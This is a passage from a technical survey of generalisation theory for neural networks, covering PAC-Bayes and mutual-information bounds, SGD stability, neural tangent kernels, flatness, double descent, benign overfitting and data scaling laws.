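The ideal divergence would compare the distributions over functions that P and Q induce, not the distributions over weights. It can only be smaller, because mapping weights to functions discards differences and never creates any. Valle-Pérez and Louis use one case in which it has a simple form. Let P(fit) be the probability that a network with weights drawn from the prior classifies all n training examples correctly. Choose Q to be the prior restricted to the functions that do so. Each such function has probability 1/P(fit) times as large under Q as under P, so

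KL(Q‖P) = ln(1/P(fit)).

The training error of Q is zero, so the kl form becomes

−ln(1 − true error of Q) ≤ ( ln(1/P(fit)) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / n.

P(fit) is the probability that random weights reproduce all the training labels. It equals the marginal likelihood when the likelihood is 1 for weights that do so and 0 otherwise, and Q is then the Bayesian posterior. If P(fit) is e^(−1000) for 10,000 examples, the true error of Q is at most 9.6%.

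This bound depends on the labels, as a useful bound must. With two classes, the probabilities of all 2^n labellings of the training inputs add to one, so their average is 2^(−n). For random labels, ln(1/P(fit)) is therefore on average at least n ln 2, which makes the bound at least 50%. Labels that follow a pattern random networks often produce have a much higher P(fit), and so a much lower bound.

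The dependence on n follows from factoring P(fit) into a product with one factor per example. Each factor is the probability that a network drawn at random from those that fit the earlier examples also gets the next one right. The bound is therefore roughly the average error of such networks as the training set grows to n examples. If the error falls like n^(−a) with a below 1, the average falls at the same rate but is about 1/(1 − a) times as large as the error at n. For a = 1/2, the bound would be about twice the error.

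W affects the bound only through the distribution of functions that random weights produce, and this distribution converges as the network becomes wider. Each output of a wide random network is a sum of many small contributions, so by the central limit theorem its outputs on any finite set of inputs approach a joint normal distribution. The limit is a Gaussian process whose covariances depend on the architecture and the inputs. P(fit) is then the probability that a normal vector with n entries has the right sign in every entry. Sampling cannot estimate a probability as small as e^(−1000), so one has to approximate it analytically. Because of this approximation and the assumption of infinite width, the result is an estimate rather than a strict guarantee.

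The bound applies to networks drawn at random from those that fit the data. It carries over to SGD only if SGD picks functions with similar probabilities. *Position* notes that the Gaussian process does not model the features a network learns in training, and that the bound cannot reflect the choice of optimiser. The bound nevertheless follows measured learning curves well, as a later section describes. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* cautions that the tightest PAC-Bayes bounds in deep learning have a limited connection to the marginal likelihood.

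### A prior over data distributions

Vashishtha proposes to remove W from the bound by putting the prior on the data distribution instead of the weights. The prior is a Dirichlet process, a standard distribution over distributions, and updating it on the training examples gives a posterior. Running the training algorithm on data distributions drawn from this prior and posterior gives a prior and a posterior over weights. Their KL divergence cannot exceed the divergence between the two Dirichlet processes. Vashishtha computes the divergence between the Dirichlet processes by dividing the input space into 256 cells and using a formula that depends only on how many examples fall into each cell. On MNIST this gives bounds between 8.8% and 16.1% for networks with 7,850 to 4.2 million weights.

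A gap in the proof invalidates these bounds. Grouping the data into cells discards differences between the original and updated processes, so the formula gives a lower bound on the full divergence, but the theorem requires an upper bound. With a single cell, the formula gives zero for any training algorithm. At n = 60,000, the theorem would then limit the generalisation gap to about 0.9 points, even for a network that memorised random labels. If the prior's base distribution is continuous, the full divergence is infinite, because the updated process gives positive probability to the exact training examples, which have probability zero under the original process.

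Each of the six reported bounds equals the network's training error plus 8.7 percentage points. The cells divide only the inputs, so the added term would be the same if the labels were random. Dziugaite and Roy trained a network on random labels to a training error of 0.7%. This method would certify that its true error is at most about 10%, when it is wrong half the time.

### From a randomised network to a fixed one

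PAC-Bayes bounds limit the average error of networks drawn from Q, but practitioners usually want one fixed network, such as the one at the centre of Q. Its error can be lower than the average. With a random prior, the fully connected network of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had a test error of 5.6% at the centre of Q, compared with 9.2% for random draws from Q. The bound does not limit the central network's error, because a single point has probability zero under a continuous Q.

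The bound does cover one fixed predictor, the majority vote over Q. If the vote is wrong on an input, at least half of the networks are wrong on it, so the vote's error is at most twice the average error of the networks. A bound of 16.1% on the average error therefore gives a bound of 32.2% on the vote's error. In practice voting usually lowers the error, so the factor of 2 is often a large overestimate.

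One can also draw the weights once and keep them. García-Pérez and colleagues trace bounds for this case to 2007 work by Olivier Catoni and by Gilles Blanchard and François Fleuret. The proof follows the same steps as before, except that ln(q(w)/p(w)) for the drawn weights replaces its average, the KL divergence. For two normal distributions with equal variances, this quantity varies around the divergence by about √(2·KL), or 100 for a divergence of 5,000, so the bound barely changes. In the bound of Valle-Pérez and Louis, the ratio is the same for every function that fits, so a single draw gives exactly the same bound. However, the rule for choosing Q from the data must be fixed in advance, and the drawn network still contains the noise.

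Removing the noise requires showing that it does not alter the predictions. The norm-based PAC-Bayes bounds of 2018 rely on the margin for this, while Bazinet and colleagues measure disagreement on unlabelled inputs.

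## Can a bound use what training does rather than what the network could do?

PAC-Bayes and compression bounds depend on the weights that training found, but they hold regardless of how it found them. Other bounds use properties of the training process. Bounds on the whole class are vacuous because the class includes functions that memorise the training data. If training on real data never comes near those functions, it is enough to bound the error of the network that training returns, or of the networks it passes through.

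### Replacing one training example

A predictor that barely changes when one training example changes cannot have memorised that example. Olivier Bousquet and André Elisseeff built a theory on this idea in 2002, and Hardt, Recht and Singer applied it to SGD in *Train faster, generalize better* (2015).

An algorithm is ε-uniformly stable if, for any two data sets that differ in one example, the expected losses of the two trained networks differ by at most ε on every input. The expected generalisation gap is then at most ε. To see why, take a training example z and a fresh example z′. By symmetry, the average training loss equals the average loss on z′ of a network trained with z′ in place of z. The true error is the average loss on z′ of the network trained with z. The two training sets differ in one example, so these averages differ by at most ε.

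To find ε for SGD, Hardt and colleagues run it on two such data sets with the same random choices. Each step uses one example. Let G be the greatest length of a gradient, and let κ limit how fast the gradient changes as the weights move. If the loss is a convex function of the weights and no step size exceeds 2/κ, a step on a shared example never drives the two runs apart. With probability 1/n a step uses the example that differs, which adds at most 2G times the step size η_t to the distance between the runs. After T steps,

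ε ≤ 2G² (η_1 + ⋯ + η_T) / n.

A network's loss is not convex, so even a step on a shared example can multiply the distance by up to 1 + κη_t. Hardt and colleagues therefore assume that the step sizes shrink at least as fast as c/t. SGD usually runs for a long time before it meets the example that differs, and by then the steps are small. For losses between 0 and 1, ε is then of order

T^(κc/(κc+1)) / n.

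With 50,000 examples and 100 passes (5 million steps), this is about 0.04 for κc = 1 and about 25 for κc = 10. With constant step sizes, the same argument lets the distance grow exponentially with T. The number of parameters W does not appear in the bound, but G and κ depend on the network and can grow exponentially with depth. Dropout and gradient clipping reduce G, and weight decay offsets κ, so the theory gives one reason why these techniques help. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026) extends the approach to SGD with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next.

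Hardt and colleagues conclude that a network that fits its training data in a reasonable number of steps must generalise. Zhang and colleagues' experiments cast doubt on this, because their networks fitted random labels almost as quickly as true ones. The uniform stability ε is the same for both kinds of label, provided the number of steps is the same. The gap on random labels is about 0.9, so ε must be at least that large for the run on random labels. ε grows at most in proportion to the number of steps, so if random labels take three times as many steps, ε is at least about 0.3 for the run on true labels. Inception's gap on true labels without regularisers was only 0.14.

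### Information in the weights

Averaging over samples from the actual distribution, instead of taking the worst case, lets a bound depend on the labels. Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, do this with the mutual information I between the training sample and the trained weights. Mutual information measures how much one learns about the sample by seeing the weights, and it is zero if the two are independent. The expected gap is at most

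√( 2σ² I / n ),

where σ limits how widely the loss of a fixed network varies between examples. For losses between 0 and 1, σ can be 1/2, and the bound becomes √(I/(2n)). With n = 50,000, an information of 1,000 nats (units of the natural logarithm) allows a gap of 10 percentage points.

The proof uses the same change of measure as PAC-Bayes. If the weights were independent of the sample, the average training error would equal the average true error. The mutual information between the weights and the sample limits how far apart these two averages can be. This mutual information equals the average KL divergence between the distribution of the weights after training on a given sample and their distribution over all samples, so it is the smallest average KL divergence that any fixed prior could achieve in a PAC-Bayes bound.

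For a network that memorises 50,000 random ten-class labels, I is at least about 115,000 nats, and the bound is as vacuous as the Occam bound. True labels impose no such minimum, but it is difficult to show that I is small for a particular algorithm. If the weights lie in a ball of radius B and we round them to a grid of spacing about 1/√n, I is at most of order W ln(2B√(Wn)), which again depends on the parameter count W. For Zhang and colleagues' network of 1,735,178 parameters and B = 100, the bound is 17.6, or 1,760 percentage points. Without rounding, I can be infinite, because a real number has infinitely many digits that can record the sample.

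*Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error* (2019) avoids some of this trouble by using the information between the weights and a single training example. For example, if the algorithm only averages n normally distributed numbers, the sample determines the average exactly. The average therefore has infinite mutual information with the whole sample, but only about 1/(2n) with any one number.

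One can also design the learning algorithm to limit I. Xu and Raginsky add noise to the learned solution, or penalise the information directly. The penalty leads to the Gibbs algorithm, which draws weights with a probability that falls exponentially with their training loss, much like the tempered posteriors described earlier. Their bound also holds only on average over samples. In the version that holds with probability 1 − δ, the required sample size n includes a term I/δ, so a failure probability of 5% multiplies I by twenty.

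### Very wide networks as linear models

For extremely wide networks, theorists can describe training itself. Let w₀ be the initial weights. Near them, the network is approximately linear in its weights:

f_w(x) ≈ f_{w₀}(x) + ∇f_{w₀}(x) · (w − w₀),

where the gradient is taken with respect to the weights. Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler showed in 2018 that this becomes exact as the width tends to infinity, under a suitable scaling of the weights. A wide network has so many weights that tiny changes to each are enough to fit the data. Training then amounts to fitting a linear model whose inputs are the gradients. The inner products of the gradients at the training inputs x_i and x_j form an n × n matrix H, the neural tangent kernel matrix.

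If the initial outputs are zero, gradient descent on the squared loss converges to the nearest weights that fit all the labels y. Their squared distance from w₀ is yᵀH⁻¹y. The bound for a linear classifier with weights of limited length then gives a gap of order

√( yᵀH⁻¹y / n ).

Sanjeev Arora, Simon Du and colleagues proved a bound of this kind in 2019 for sufficiently wide networks. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification*, state it with an extra factor L for the depth. The bound depends on the labels and does not include the width. Suppose the diagonal entries of H are 1. If the labels, +1 or −1, are proportional to an eigenvector of H whose eigenvalue is n/10, then yᵀH⁻¹y is 10, and the bound is about 3 percentage points at n = 10,000 before constants. For random labels, yᵀH⁻¹y averages at least n, so the bound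 is vacuous. It also fails if H has an eigenvalue of zero, and Li and colleagues note that the smallest eigenvalue tends to zero as n grows.

In the linear regime, the gradients at the random initial weights fix the features, and training only determines how they are combined. Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, object that this leaves out feature learning, the change in a network's internal representations during training, which they regard as the driver of generalisation in practice. The linear approximation typically breaks down at realistic widths, so a tangent-kernel bound applies to a different learner from the one practitioners train.

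Li and colleagues themselves derive rates for classification without inverting H. They assume that some direction in weight space, of length 1, raises the score of the correct class at a rate of at least γ on every training example. Moving from w₀ a distance of 2 ln(T)/γ in this direction gives a reference network with a training loss of at most 1/T. They prove that gradient descent stays within a distance of order 1/γ of this reference, up to logarithms. The network is almost linear there, so its Rademacher complexity is about 1/(γ√n). Because the logistic loss is smooth and the training loss is close to zero, the gap is of the order of the square of this complexity. The true loss, averaged over the training steps, is at most of order

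L⁶ / (γ² n),

up to logarithms. Earlier results for deep networks either fell only like 1/√n, or required smooth activations and grew exponentially with L. Here the dependence on n and γ is the best possible, apart from logarithms. The factor L⁶ is still a million at ten layers.

The width does not appear in this rate either, but the theorem requires it to be at least of order n³L¹⁶d/γ⁸ for d inputs. For two layers, 1,000 examples, ten inputs and γ = 0.1, that is about 7 × 10²² units per layer. Li and colleagues trained two-layer networks of only 128 units on a problem in which two of the d inputs determine the label. The margin γ for this problem is of order 1/d, so the theorem predicts an error of order d²/n, and the measured error was about 0.15d²/n. This suggests that the rate holds far outside the theorem's conditions, at least on this problem. For regression, the gradient-descent rates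 of Kohler and colleagues described earlier also rely on a nearly linear network.

### How much flatness guarantees

Training is harder to analyse at ordinary widths, but the step size still restricts where it can end. Suppose the loss near a minimum is λw²/2 for a single weight w. A gradient step of size η multiplies w by 1 − ηλ, which brings it closer to the minimum only if λ is below 2/η. With many weights, the same condition applies to the largest curvature of the loss in any direction. Gradient descent with a large step size can therefore settle only in flat minima.

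Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, ask how well networks with two layers and d inputs generalise if one knows only that they satisfy this limit. For inputs distributed uniformly over a ball of radius 1, they prove that the largest gap among such networks is at most of order

n^(−1/(2d+2)),

up to logarithms, whatever the width. The gap tends to zero, so flatness does imply generalisation. However, they also prove that no method of estimating the true error from the sample can have a worst-case gap that shrinks faster than n^(−2/(d+1)). With ten inputs, halving the gap takes at least 45 times as much data by the lower bound, and 4.2 million times as much by the upper one. Networks that training with weight decay keeps at low norm have a gap of order n^(−1/4) in any dimension, so for them 16 times as much data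 is enough.

The proof shows that flatness limits a weighted version of the path norm. The weighting multiplies each hidden unit's contribution by a factor that depends on how many inputs activate the unit, and this factor is almost zero for a unit active only near the edge of the ball. Such a unit can have large weights without making the minimum sharp, because changing them affects the network's output on few training examples. A high-dimensional ball has exponentially many separate regions near its edge, so a flat network can fit noise by using a different unit in each region.

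Liang and colleagues observed this in a network with 2,048 hidden units that learned a linear function of ten inputs from 512 noisy examples. With a step size of 0.9 and no weight decay, each unit was active on at most about 10% of the examples, and the mean squared error was 1.1. With a step size of 0.01 and weight decay, the error was 0.055. Both settings changed, so the comparison does not separate their effects. The theorem covers only two-layer networks and uniformly distributed inputs, whereas real images may concentrate near a surface of much lower dimension.

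PAC-Bayes bounds do not rely on flatness alone, since they also include the distance that the weights have moved from the prior.

### The path that training takes

A further approach bounds the gap for every set of weights that training visits. Leroux, Marcus and Roger (2026), in *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, show that most such bounds have the form

√( (complexity of the path + dependence of the path on the sample + ln(1/δ)) / n ).

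The complexity of the training path replaces the parameter count W in the bound. Covering a W-dimensional ball to within distance ε takes about (1/ε)^W points, but covering a path with a lower dimension takes far fewer. If the number of points needed grows like (1/ε)^D as ε shrinks, then D is the path's fractal dimension, which is 1 for a smooth curve and can be any number up to W for an irregular one.

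Newer measures use the distances between the points that training visits. The lifetime sum connects all the points by the shortest network of straight edges, then adds up the edge lengths, each raised to a power α between 0 and 1. If the path stays in a few tight clusters, most edges are short and the sum is small. Positive magnitude estimates how many distinct points the path appears to have at a given scale. The bounds depend on the logarithm of each measure.

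The complexity term is usually small. With α = 0, every edge counts as 1, so the lifetime sum is the number of steps. For a million steps and 50,000 examples, the complexity term then adds only about 5 percentage points to the bound for any network. Any memorisation must therefore increase the other term, which measures how much information the path contains about the sample. This term is at least the mutual information I, so it is at least 115,000 nats for a network that memorises random labels. Leroux and colleagues call such terms essentially intractable for SGD and for Adam, a common variant that adapts the step size of each weight.

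Mario Tuci and colleagues replace the intractable term with a stability constant β_n for the whole path, and the bound then scales with β_n^(1/3). If β_n shrinks like 1/n, the bound shrinks like n^(−1/3), which is slower than the usual n^(−1/2). Using the bound also requires proving that the path is stable, which raises the same difficulties as proving stability for a single network. In their survey, Leroux and colleagues give no numerical values for any of these bounds. Two researchers who developed several of the bounds supervised the survey.

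### The directions that the features use

Li and Xu give each network its own complexity. Fix a prior over the networks before training, and let p(ε) be the prior probability of all networks whose losses differ from those of the trained network by at most ε on average. Apart from constants and a small term for the failure probability, the gap is at most

ε + √( ln(1/p(ε)) / n )

for the best choice of ε. This resembles the Occam bound, but it uses the probability of a whole neighbourhood instead of one function. It therefore works for continuous weights, and it applies to the trained network itself, without added noise.

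Estimating p(ε) requires knowing how many nearby settings of the weights compute almost the same function. Li and Xu replace the weights one layer at a time and track the change in the output. A change in layer i matters only through its product with the features that enter the layer. If the features of the training examples lie mostly along r_i directions, changes to the weights in all other directions hardly matter. Each of the layer's h_i units then has only r_i relevant weights. The prior cannot know the r_i directions in advance, and this adds about h_{i−1} r_i, where h_{i−1} is the number of features entering the layer. The gap is then of order

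√( Σ (h_{i−1} + h_i) r_i / n ),

up to logarithmic factors. Li and Xu call the sum, with its logarithms, the pointwise Riemannian dimension. The same count describes a weight matrix of rank r_i, although here the features have low rank and the weights need not. Norms enter only through logarithms if the features have a few dominant directions.

They computed the dimension for fully connected networks with nine hidden layers on MNIST and for residual networks on CIFAR-10. The last two columns give the square root of the dimension divided by n and the measured gap, both as fractions, so a value above 1 is vacuous.

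| Network | W | Riemannian dimension | √(dimension / n) | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, width 64 | 6.0 million | 64.3 million | 32.7 | 0.021 |
| Fully connected, width 4,096 | 114.9 million | 48.0 million | 28.3 | 0.021 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.27 million | 8.8 million | 13.3 | 0.075 |
| ResNet-110 | 1.72 million | 2.6 million | 7.2 | 0.058 |

On MNIST, the dimension fell with every increase in width. On CIFAR-10, it rose slightly from ResNet-20 to ResNet-32 and then fell. A bound for large networks would ideally follow this downward trend, whereas parameter counting gives the opposite. In the widest fully connected network, the later layers used only 12 to 22 of their 4,096 directions, while the second layer used all of its 2,048. But the dimension is larger than W in every network except that one, and all the bounds are vacuous.

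The computed values also rest on unproved conditions. Li and Xu's unconditional theorem uses the features of new inputs, which nobody can observe in full. To compute the dimension from the training sample alone, one must assume that new inputs have little weight in directions that the sample barely uses. Li and Xu leave proving this as an open problem. They also estimate each layer's effect on the output by multiplying the spectral norms of the later layers, which is valid only if that product is an upper limit throughout the neighbourhood. The theorems cover fully connected networks, so they do not apply to the ResNet figures.

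### The quality of the representation

Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Parameter Space*, obtain much smaller numbers from the last hidden layer. They divide the training set into five parts, train a network on four of them, and use the fifth for measurement. They feed each held-out image through this network and find the training images with the most similar last-layer features. The majority label among these k nearest neighbours is the prediction. The error of the final network, trained on all the data, is then at most the sum of three terms:

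- the error of the nearest-neighbour rule,
- how often that rule disagrees with the network trained on four parts,
- how often that network disagrees with the final one.

This applies the disagreement argument of Bazinet and colleagues twice. Göring and colleagues measure the first two terms on the held-out part and the third on separate unlabelled images, and add an allowance for sampling error to each. W does not appear in the bound, and the allowances shrink at least as fast as 1/√n, ignoring logarithmic factors.

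For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the bound is 12.4% and the test error is 4.3%. The measured terms contribute 5.7, 1.8 and 1.2 points to the bound, and the allowances make up most of the rest. On CIFAR-100, the bound is 44.6% and the test error is 19.4%. For fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, the bound is vacuous at 95.5%, although the test error is 44.6%.

Held-out labels account for much of this tightness, as they do for the surrogate bounds. The held-out part could instead be used to measure directly the error of the network trained on the other four parts. That error cannot exceed the sum of the first two measured terms, so skipping the nearest-neighbour rule would give a bound at least as tight, apart from the allowances. Measuring all three terms does, however, show where a network fails. For a small vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100, all three were large, including a disagreement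 of 35.4 points between the networks trained on part and all of the data.

Göring and colleagues also tested whether the representation affects generalisation or only accompanies it. They trained six-layer networks on photographs of house numbers, with a penalty that pushes apart the features of images from the same class. Training accuracy stayed near 100%, while test accuracy fell towards 10%, the level of random guessing. This supports the idea that the representation affects generalisation, though the penalty acted on every hidden layer and may have changed more than how the features group by class.

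## How does test error change as parameters and examples are added?

Test error in trained networks follows the U-shaped curve described in statistics textbooks only up to a certain model size. On that curve, a model with too few parameters misses part of the pattern in the data, and one with too many also fits the noise, so the best size lies in between. Bounds that count parameters also lead to choosing an intermediate size.

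### The second descent

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2019), in *Reconciling modern machine-learning practice and the classical bias–variance trade-off*, extended the U-shaped curve of test error past the interpolation threshold, the size at which a model first becomes able to fit its training data exactly. They first trained two-layer networks on 10,000 MNIST images, keeping the weights of the N hidden units random and fitting only the output weights. When several settings of the output weights fitted the data exactly, they chose the one with the smallest norm. Test error followed the U up to a peak at N = 10,000, where the network did no better than guessing. Beyond the peak, it fell below the lowest point of the U, and it was lowest in the limit of infinite N. They named this curve double descent, though Wilson traces the effect back at least to Manfred Opper's work three decades ago.

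A fully trained network with one hidden layer behaved similarly on 4,000 MNIST images. The threshold was near 40,000 parameters (about 50 hidden units), the number of examples times the number of classes. By the same count, fitting ImageNet exactly would take about a billion parameters. Many ImageNet networks have fewer, so Belkin and colleagues expected the classical curve to apply to them. This count is only a rough guide, because Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet network fitted 95% of random labels with far fewer parameters.

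Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, looked for the effect in larger networks. They varied the width of ResNet-18, trained it for up to 4,000 passes through the data, and mislabelled up to 20% of the training images. On CIFAR-10 with label noise, test error peaked at about the width where training error reached zero, but without label noise it only levelled off there. On CIFAR-100 the peak appeared even with correct labels, as it did for transformers (the standard architecture for language) translating between German and English.

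The location of the peak depends on more than the number of parameters. Nakkiran and colleagues define the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples on which it reaches almost zero training error. They hypothesise that test error can rise with complexity only when this number is close to n. Label noise, data augmentation and more examples make the training set harder to fit, and each moved the peak towards larger networks. Longer training raises the effective complexity, so a large network's test error can fall, rise and fall again during a single run. The VC dimension cannot locate the peak because it does not depend on the labels or the training time.

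The hypothesis is informal. Nakkiran and colleagues count a training error of up to 10% as "almost zero" without a principled reason for this value, and they do not define what counts as close to n. Stopping training when the test error is lowest usually removes the peak, although ResNets trained on CIFAR-100 with correct labels still showed one.

### The peak in linear regression

Linear regression shows the same peak, and we can calculate it there. Let each input x have p independent standard normal entries, and let y = β·x + noise, where the noise has variance σ². The excess risk of an estimate β̂ is then |β̂ − β|². Let X be the n × p matrix of training inputs.

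If p is below n, least squares has one solution, and its error is (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ times the vector of noise values. The average squared length of this error is σ² times the average sum of the diagonal entries of (XᵀX)⁻¹. For normal inputs this gives

excess risk = σ²p / (n − p − 1).

If p is above n, infinitely many weight vectors fit the data exactly. Gradient descent started from zero finds the shortest of them, because every gradient is a combination of the training inputs and the weights never leave the n-dimensional space that these inputs span. This minimum-norm solution keeps only the part of β that lies in that space, on average a share n/p of its squared length. Fitting the noise adds a second error, so

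excess risk = |β|²(1 − n/p) + σ²n / (p − n − 1).

The table gives the excess risk for n = 100 and σ² = |β|² = 1. The last column is for ridge regression, which adds a penalty proportional to the squared length of β̂. Its values are the limits for large n and p at the same ratio p/n, with the best possible penalty.

| p | Least squares | Best ridge penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 | 0.41 |
| 90 | 10.0 | 0.59 |
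| 110 | 11.2 | 0.64 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 0.95 |

Near p = n, the training inputs barely vary in some directions, and fitting the noise there takes very large weights. With more features, smaller weights can fit the same noise, so the error falls again. Belkin and colleagues saw this in their random-feature networks, where the norm of the output weights was largest at the threshold.

At p = 1,000, however, the excess risk is no better than the |β|² = 1 from predicting zero for every input. The weights have shrunk so far that the model has lost 90% of the signal. Ridge regression has no peak, and *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019) proves that with the best penalty its limiting risk is lower than that of minimum-norm least squares at every ratio of p to n. The peak therefore comes more from fitting without a penalty than from having many parameters.

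Larger models can still have lower test error if their additional features carry signal. *Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2019) analyses a model that uses only some of the relevant features, so the omitted ones act as additional noise. Suppose β has squared length 1 spread evenly over 200 features, σ² is 0.1 and n is 100. The excess risk is then 1.0 with no features, 1.6 with 50, 6.6 with 110 and 0.60 with all 200, so the best model in this example has twice as many parameters as examples.

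The same formulas show that more data can hurt, which is the subject of *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019). With p fixed at 100 and σ² = |β|² = 1, the excess risk is 1.5 with 50 examples, 11.1 with 110 and 1.0 with 200. Nakkiran and colleagues found that some transformers also translated worse after training on 18,000 sentences than on 4,000. Over a range of sizes, their convolutional networks did no better on CIFAR-10 when trained on four times as many images. They never saw more data hurt when they stopped training at the best moment.

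### When fitting noise is harmless

In the linear model above, the input varies equally in all directions. In 2020, Peter Bartlett, Philip Long, Gábor Lugosi and Alexander Tsigler studied what they called benign overfitting, where a minimum-norm solution fits noisy data exactly and still predicts almost as well as the best possible rule. They showed that whether this happens depends on how the variance of the input is distributed over its directions.

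Suppose the inputs of 1,000 training examples have five strong directions of variance 1, which carry all the signal, and 100,000 weak directions of variance 0.0001. In the weak directions, each input has a squared length of about 10, and any two inputs are nearly orthogonal. For the strong directions, this has the same effect as a ridge penalty of 10. The squared inputs in each strong direction sum to about 1,000 over the sample, so the penalty shrinks the signal by only about 1%.

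The weak directions fit whatever the strong ones leave unexplained, which is mostly noise. Their weights are small and spread over 100,000 directions, so they have little effect on predictions for new inputs. They add about σ² × 1,000/100,000, or 1% of the noise variance, to the test error. Estimating the five strong weights adds another 0.5%. The total increase is about 0.015σ², although the model has 100 parameters per example and zero training error. If all 100,005 directions had equal variance, the same model would lose 99% of the signal.

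The general theorem replaces the counts 5 and 100,000 with quantities defined for any list of variances λ_1 ≥ λ_2 ≥ …. Two effective ranks describe the directions after the k-th:

r_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + ⋯) / λ_{k+1},  R_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + ⋯)² / (λ_{k+1}² + λ_{k+2}² + ⋯).

Both equal the number of remaining directions if these have equal variance, and both are smaller if a few of them dominate. Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a constant times n. The directions up to k* are the strong ones. The noise then adds an excess risk of order

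σ² ( k*/n + n/R_{k*} ),

and Bartlett and his co-authors prove a matching lower bound. The loss of signal vanishes if r_0/n tends to zero. Overfitting is therefore benign if r_0/n, k*/n and n/R_{k*} all tend to zero as n grows. In the example r_0 is 15, k* is 5 and R_{k*} is 100,000.

These conditions are hard to meet for a fixed distribution. Variances proportional to 1/(i ln²(i + 1)) satisfy them, but variances proportional to 1/i² do not, because k* then grows in proportion to n and the noise always adds a constant fraction of σ² to the excess risk. Neil Mallinar and colleagues called this intermediate case "tempered" overfitting in 2022 and found it in deep networks trained to fit noisy labels. The conditions are easier to meet if the number of weak directions grows faster than n.

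The theorem applies directly to networks only where they behave like linear models, as very wide ones do. In 2022, Spencer Frei, Niladri Chatterji and Bartlett went beyond this case. They proved that a two-layer network trained by gradient descent until it fits every label, including a constant fraction of wrong ones, still has close to the lowest possible error on new data. Their proof assumes that the inputs come from two well-separated clusters and have dimension at least of order n², so any two inputs are almost orthogonal. Yuan Cao and colleagues showed in the same year that overfitting in a two-layer convolutional network can be harmless or harmful, depending on the strength of the signal relative to the noise in the inputs. Neither result covers deep networks on data such as natural images.

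### Learning a rule together with its exceptions

Work on benign overfitting treats memorised labels as harmless noise, but some exceptions are worth remembering, such as the irregular past tense of "go". In *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (*Physical Review X*), Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) study a learner that must both learn a rule and memorise facts that need not follow it. Each input x is a normally distributed vector with d entries. With probability 1 − ε its label follows the rule, which is the sign of w·x for a hidden vector w. Otherwise the label is a random +1 or −1, called a "fact". The learner does not know which labels are facts. Farné and colleagues measure how often it gets the rule wrong on new inputs and how often it fails to recall a fact from training, in the limit where d and the number of training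 examples n grow in proportion.

Kernel ridge regression can do well on both measures, which a linear classifier cannot do with any ridge penalty. For suitable kernels, it is equivalent to a two-layer network of infinite width with random hidden weights. In high dimensions, such a kernel acts as a linear part of strength a (μ_1² in the paper) plus a nonlinear part of strength b (μ_⋆²). The nonlinear part is close to zero between any two different inputs, but contributes b when an input is compared with itself. It therefore acts as a ridge penalty of size b on the linear rule, and also lets the learner store the label of each training input separately. The weak directions play the same role in benign overfitting.

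Farné and colleagues derive the best explicit penalty for learning the rule with squared loss. It is

a·( π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1 ) − b,

or zero if this is negative. With 10% facts, the bracket is about 0.94. A kernel with b = 0.94a needs no further penalty, so it recalls every fact and reaches the lowest rule error that any of these kernels can achieve. For a ReLU network with random hidden weights, b is only about 0.36a. It reaches the same rule error with an explicit penalty, but then forgets some of the facts. If b exceeds 0.94a, recall is perfect but the built-in penalty is too large for the rule.

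Kernel methods can learn the rule while recalling the facts, but with squared loss their rule error falls only like (n/d)^(−1/2) as the number of examples per input dimension, n/d, grows. This holds for every kernel and penalty, whereas the best possible method reaches (n/d)^(−1). With 10% facts and n/d = 100, the leading terms are about 3.1% and 0.7%. Numerical results suggest the same slow rate for the hinge loss, which penalises only small or negative margins. Farné and colleagues leave open whether any network can reach the fast rate and still recall the facts. Saravanan's *Bayes-Optimal Coexistence via Fact Localizability in Trainable-Feature Decoder-Only Transformers* addresses a related question for transformers that learn their features. His condition for exact recall without losing accuracy on the rule concerns sparse facts and how well the network can isolate them from the rule.

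A test on real images suggests that learned features reduce the conflict. Farné and colleagues trained networks to separate cats from dogs on 6,144 CIFAR-10 images, 1,228 of which were cars with random labels. They froze each network's features and refitted its output layer with different ridge penalties. With random features, the classifier with the best test error failed to reproduce a substantial share of the car labels, whereas with features from a trained four-layer convolutional network, it reproduced all of them. The experiment does not show how training produces such features or whether depth is the reason.

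*Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence* reports a similar effect of size in two-layer networks that learn modular arithmetic (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) from data with many wrong labels. Under suitable training settings, larger networks tended to generalise better, even though they memorised the wrong labels faster than they learned the correct ones.

### Power laws in the number of examples

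Away from the peak, more data usually helps, and the improvement is often regular enough to predict. Joel Hestness and colleagues found in 2017 that test error falls as a power of n in image recognition, speech recognition, translation and language modelling. Jared Kaplan and colleagues fitted similar laws to language models in 2020, for both the number of parameters and the number of training tokens (words or word fragments). Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues revised them in 2022 with the formula

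loss = 1.69 + 406/W^0.34 + 411/n^0.28,

where n counts tokens. The constant 1.69 is the loss that remains with unlimited data and parameters.

The fitted exponent depends on whether one subtracts such a floor. Kaplan and colleagues fitted the whole loss and found an exponent of 0.095 in n. Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent of 0.28 describes only the part of the loss that more data can remove, so it is the one to compare with rates for excess risk.

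| Measurement | Exponent of n | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classification error (Hestness and colleagues) | 0.31 | 9 times |
| Language-model loss above the floor (Hoffmann and colleagues) | 0.28 | 12 times |
| Loss of chemistry models (2025) | 0.54 | 3.6 times |
| *Slow rate, 1/√n* | 0.5 | 4 times |
| *Fast rate, 1/n* | 1 | 2 times |

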